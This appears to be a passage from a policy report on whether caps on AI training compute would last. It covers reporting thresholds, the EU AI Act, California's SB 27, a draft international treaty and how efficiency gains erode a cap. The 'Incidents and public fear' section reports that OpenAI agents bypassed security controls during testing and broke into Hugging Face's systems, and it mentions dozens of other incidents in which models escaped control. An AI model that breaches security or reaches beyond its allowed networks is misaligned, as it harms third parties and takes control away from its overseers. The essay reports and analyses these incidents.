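The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the last column measures what the models could do rather than what ordinary customers could get from them. This is the relevant comparison for a control meant to keep the full capability from foreign attackers. By this measure, the best American models outperformed every open model in July 2026. A control on them could therefore have denied attackers some capability, although a Chinese model could have reproduced the particular demonstration that led to the June order.

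Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reported on 1 July that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks. The government tests suggest less Chinese progress. But K3 completed one attack from start to finish and scored 32% overall on the browser test, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model.

The June order also gave foreign users a reason to prefer models that Washington can't withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a fallback. European satellite makers responded similarly to the 1999 control, by designing satellites without American parts. Replacing a model is often much quicker than redesigning a satellite, so American developers could lose wary customers sooner, even if the government never issues another order.

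## Whether a cap on training compute would last

No government can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. A cap on training compute would apply before the model exists. No government has adopted such a cap, but several have adopted reporting thresholds. A developer that uses more than a certain number of operations to train a model must tell the authorities about it or take precautions with it, but may still train a model of any size.

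### Thresholds that trigger duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rules it proposed in September 2024. A week before the revocation, Biden's officials had issued a control on model weights that used the same threshold, but the government never enforced it.

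The European Union's AI Act has fared better. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks, though it can argue that its model poses no such risk. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027, but the Commission began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

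California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. AB 1, a bill introduced in December 2026, would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and place outside evaluators in the largest companies. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The one that matters most to state laws is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft released in June. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would not limit how much compute they use.

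These compute thresholds have become outdated quickly. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Biden's reporting rule would not have covered those models, because it applied only above 10²⁶ operations.

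### California's proposed cap

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its two main limits, which would start on 1 April 2027:

- A very large developer could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development. This includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
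- For a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights, the developer could train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank. A developer counts as very large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, the office could also slow progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing for safety work.

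Unlike a limit on the amount of computing power used for research, a limit on the share lets research computing grow with the developer's total. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research and the law lowers this to 30%. If its total computing power doubles every year, its research computing will return to the old level after 12 months. That will still be half of what it could have been without the law, but the delay will stay at about one year. The developer can also increase its research computing by buying more chips and using most of them to serve customers.

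The bill's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Becker argues that competition is pushing developers past their own safety checks, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch that companies won't risk falling behind by slowing down alone (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, think it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so".

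Some laboratory employees support SB 27 too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists two OpenAI researchers in favour and a Google DeepMind researcher who hopes his company will back it. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, likes other parts of the bill but worries about limits on a fraction of computing. These are personal views, and the companies may judge the bill differently once legislators fill in the percentage. No organised industry campaign against the bill was publicly known by 9 December, when it was two days old. Mowshowitz expects critics to say that it favours the big laboratories, and replies that they are the ones it would restrict.

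### The draft international agreement

The most detailed proposal for a cap on training compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards AI much smarter than people at every mental task, potentially for decades.

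| Size of training run or chip cluster | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only with approval, using methods on an approved list |
| Training below 10²² operations | Free |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Only in declared facilities open to inspectors |

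The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would take about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

The ban's threshold is low enough to have covered models that were already in use, such as DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training it, so they limit training compute, which inspectors can count.

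*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal, likewise borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and governments did not adopt it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their version doesn't exist either. They also acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. Lifland and colleagues see SB 27 partly as a way to gain time for an agreement of this kind.

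*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes international AI regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and that Trump has called the existential risks a "hoax". The EU still wants an agreement on AI security. It has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body that would monitor AI safety without capping AI development.

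### How fast a fixed cap erodes

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that once took *R* times the cap will fit under it after

*t* = log *R* ÷ log *g* years.

A model trained with 10²⁶ operations exceeds a cap of 10²⁴ by a factor of 100. How long the cap would block such a model depends heavily on *g*, and estimates of *g* vary.

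| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a 10²⁶ model fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 8.5 |
| Image classification, another estimate | 2.5 times | 5.0 |
| Trend that Scher and colleagues use | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 times | 2.6 |

The first two rows follow from figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023): a 97.7% fall over seven years in the computing needed to match one well-known image classifier, and a halving every nine months. The last row draws on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on one scale of capability. This let them compare models that had never been given the same test, and estimate how quickly the computing needed for a given capability was falling. One scale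 can't capture every skill, and developers tune models for different tasks, so the sixfold figure is an average with considerable uncertainty.

A government could lower the cap each year to offset these gains. If the gains are sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and to 10²² after 2.6 years. But the draft agreement doesn't restrict training below 10²², an amount a $500,000 cluster can do in a week. Within three years, inspectors would have to monitor machines that a small company can afford, and later ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

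The problem looks worse in Kaplan's account, which says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This suggests that a cap on compute alone would leave the larger cause of progress untouched. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own help with the research probably caused most of the increase (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR measured capability rather than efficiency, but if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the 2.6 years would shrink to 1.3.

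Supporters of a cap can fairly reply that it would also slow the research behind these gains, because researchers have to test new training methods, often on a large scale. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a cap cut the yearly gain from sixfold to threefold, a 10²⁴ limit would delay the 10²⁶ model by 4.2 years instead of 2.6.

How well this reply works depends on the kind of cap. SB 27 would limit all the computing a covered developer uses for frontier research, including experiments and AI agents, so it would directly slow the search for better methods. A ban on single runs above 10²⁴ operations would still let a laboratory run a thousand small experiments. The draft agreement therefore also restricts research on frontier methods. Its reason is that progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,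 alone saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of progress.

SB 27 has its own loophole because it exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations from both of its limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the exemption would cover a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today in about 15 months. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained small model can probably already beat the older, larger models that researchers could still use under a delay of several months. They want the exemption removed or revised.

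### Rival states and laboratories

A cap on training compute loses its effect when someone outside it trains the model instead, just as an export control does when the buyer finds another supplier. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

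The American chip controls would help a cap last, because American developers can slow down with less fear of losing their lead while Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. But the controls would protect that lead less if the cap were low. A shortage that stops a Chinese company from training the largest models won't stop it from training one at 10²⁴ operations, a level DeepSeek exceeded in 2024.

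The foreign-supply view therefore implies that a cap in one country would not last long unless that country's developers were far ahead. It also implies that an agreement including both the United States and China would be more likely to last, because those two countries contain most of the laboratories near the frontier and could put pressure on the rest.

### Five developers and a billion users

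Olson's argument about concentrated costs applies especially strongly to a cap on training compute. The cap would restrict a handful of very rich companies, each of which would know what it was losing, while the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would be spread over everyone alive.

Those companies are less united, however, than the computer makers of the 1990s were. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own data and offering to collaborate. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants governments to define a safe frontier in law in 2027 (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)). A company that would like to slow down but fears falling behind its rivals gains something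 from a law that slows them all, whereas no exporter had such a reason to welcome the encryption limits.

This support may not last once companies have to agree on a specific limit. Pachocki's proposal is voluntary and would rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect that later training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies that agree on slowing down can still disagree for years about what to measure, and each will tend to prefer the measure on which it does best.

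SB 53 shows how lobbying can change a law before it passes. To meet opponents' objections, its author dropped independent audits and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The changes also removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation. Losing such a power would do little harm to a disclosure law, but a compute cap that nobody can adjust would be obsolete within a few years.

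More than a billion people use AI, and they could be a larger political force than the developers. The control on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted only 18 days, partly because it took a product away from its users overnight. Under SB 27, developers could still sell access to every model they had, and they might lower their prices to make use of computing power that they could not use for research. Users would lose only models that nobody has yet built. Business customers may have less reason to object for the same reason. CalChamber (2026), California's main business lobby, attacked five other AI proposals in April because they would restrict tools that firms in the state use.

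### State law, federal override and treaty

Repealing a state statute normally requires the state's legislature and governor, but Congress can also override it without the state's consent. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Its backers had not formally introduced it by early December 2026, and the next Congress begins on 3 January. If the Act passes as drafted, California's SB 27 could lose its force before the first quarterly review.

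President Trump has also tried to stop state AI laws, signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. California State Senator Josh Becker called the order "reckless" and said that both parties had rejected an earlier attempt (*California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a lasting override requires an act of Congress or a court ruling.

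A cap has better prospects within California. *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new AI rules. But the Office of Emergency Services, which answers to the governor, would adjust the limits four times a year, so a later governor could loosen them without asking the legislature. The law could then survive for decades with a cap as loose as 95%. Commerce officials loosened the computer limits in a similar way while the statute behind them stayed in place.

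The draft agreement would make the cap much harder to loosen, but also hard to tighten, because the United States and China could each veto changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the training limits at once, but only for 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep the change. With sixfold gains a year, the cap would need lowering regularly, and either government could let it weaken by doing nothing. Earlier arms treaties also show that a veto does not prevent withdrawal. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, after 31 years, and the treaty ended.

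The brief history of compute thresholds weakly supports the view that a rule's legal form affects whether it lasts. A new President ended the American reporting rule with one signature on his first day, while the European duties, which rest on legislation, came into force when other parts of the same Act did not. But American and European leaders also disagreed about whether the duties were a good idea, which could also explain the different outcomes.

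### Incidents and public fear

Frightening events in 2026 made SB 27 possible. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents bypassed security controls during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta sued OpenAI over this in November, and the company has acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models reached outside networks. Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 would not have been seriously debated a year earlier, and says he would not have endorsed it then.

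Congress wrote the satellite control into law within months of a scandal, and the control outlasted the alarm by many years. A cap on training compute could do the same, but it might lose support if it works, because people who see fewer accidents may conclude that the danger was exaggerated, while companies will still know what the cap costs them. CoCom never had this problem, because the Soviet army remained an obvious threat whether or not the embargo worked.

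American officials who distrust China have a reason to keep chips from it, but also a reason to let American laboratories go as fast as they can. In the 1980s, a new discovery of Soviet theft was an argument for stricter controls, whereas evidence that China was secretly training a large model would be an argument for dropping a domestic cap. Only an agreement that also bound China would avoid this, and even then each side would suspect the other of hiding chips.

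### Checking what happens inside a data centre

Experience with export controls is a poor guide to how well a government could enforce a cap on training compute. Officials can inspect exports at a port, but a cap restricts what a country's own firms do in their own buildings, and nothing crosses a border when they train a model.

Inspectors would have to find out what the chips are computing, because the same chips can train a model one week and run one for customers the next. American officials who inspected exported computers in the 1990s faced a similar problem. The draft agreement would first give inspectors continuous physical access to declared facilities and later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips. Engineers have not yet developed these mechanisms.

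Lifland and colleagues note that under SB 27 each developer could choose how to count its own operations, and so could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. Independent verification of the monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. A covered company might also let a start-up use its models for research that would not count towards the company's limit, and then benefit from the results.

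Outsiders can already get some access. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has published figures on how it divides its computing power and plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of access that depends on consent. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

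The company's reason may well be sincere, and a law would face the same difficulty. To check a cap, a regulator would have to learn a laboratory's most valuable secrets. It would also need skilled staff, and the European Commission's evaluation unit began its work with 36 people (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan 2026)). A cap could easily remain in law for years while nobody outside the companies knows whether they obey it.

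### The comparison with nuclear material

People who think a cap could last have a good precedent in nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly on the material for atomic bombs. Since 1954, Congress has let private firms use it, but only under licence and with inspectors in their plants, and the government still restricts the publication of some nuclear research. These rules bind American firms first, and they have lasted for 80 years.

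The international rules have also lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving, but most people credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states low.

AI chips, like enriched uranium, are easier to control because few factories can make them, they are expensive, and a dangerous project needs many of them. A large data centre also uses enough electricity for an intelligence agency to notice. If a severe accident persuaded Washington and Beijing that neither could safely win the AI race, they could enforce a cap through a supply chain that is easier to monitor than that of almost any other general-purpose technology. Large companies that had asked for common limits would have less standing to oppose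 them, and the public could keep the AI it already used.

The comparison with plutonium fails on the most important point, which is how the cap erodes. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and international inspectors have treated eight kilograms as the significant amount for decades. If that amount had fallen sixfold every year, it would have been under 40 grams after three years, and inspectors could not have kept track of it. A thief could also copy a file of model weights, but cannot copy a bomb.

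Another difference is that the US government controlled nuclear material before anyone had built a business on it, and consumers have never had much demand for it. A cap on training compute would restrict companies that already have enormous investments and a billion customers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States and four other powers keep their weapons, while the draft agreement would require the two leading countries to stop first. The agreement would also have to work better than the treaty did, because it would fail if even one state or company built the kind of system it is meant to prevent.

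### Pressure to let the number slide

Naval limits may be the closer precedent. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap the size of their largest warships and scrapped dozens of them. Scher and colleagues cite this treaty to show that governments will accept a limit below what they already have. These governments did, but their navies then put their efforts into cruisers, which the treaty restricted much less. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Developers could respond to SB 27 as the navies did, by putting their efforts into models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations.

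A fixed cap on training compute would permit more dangerous models every year, a problem that neither limits on warships nor export controls had. The computer thresholds of the 1990s became stricter whenever officials left them alone. A training cap would also become stricter in one sense, because falling chip prices would bring more firms within reach of it. But to keep it from permitting more dangerous models, its supporters would have to get it lowered again and again, against companies that needed only to block one reduction. Developers would have little reason to spend money on repealing the cap if they could wait two or three years and train the forbidden model legally.

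A cap could avoid this if the law lowered the limit automatically each year unless officials found that efficiency had improved more slowly than expected. Developers would then have to obtain a decision in their favor to prevent a reduction, as exporters had to obtain each increase in the computer limits. They would also have a much stronger motive to attack the law, because waiting would no longer help them.
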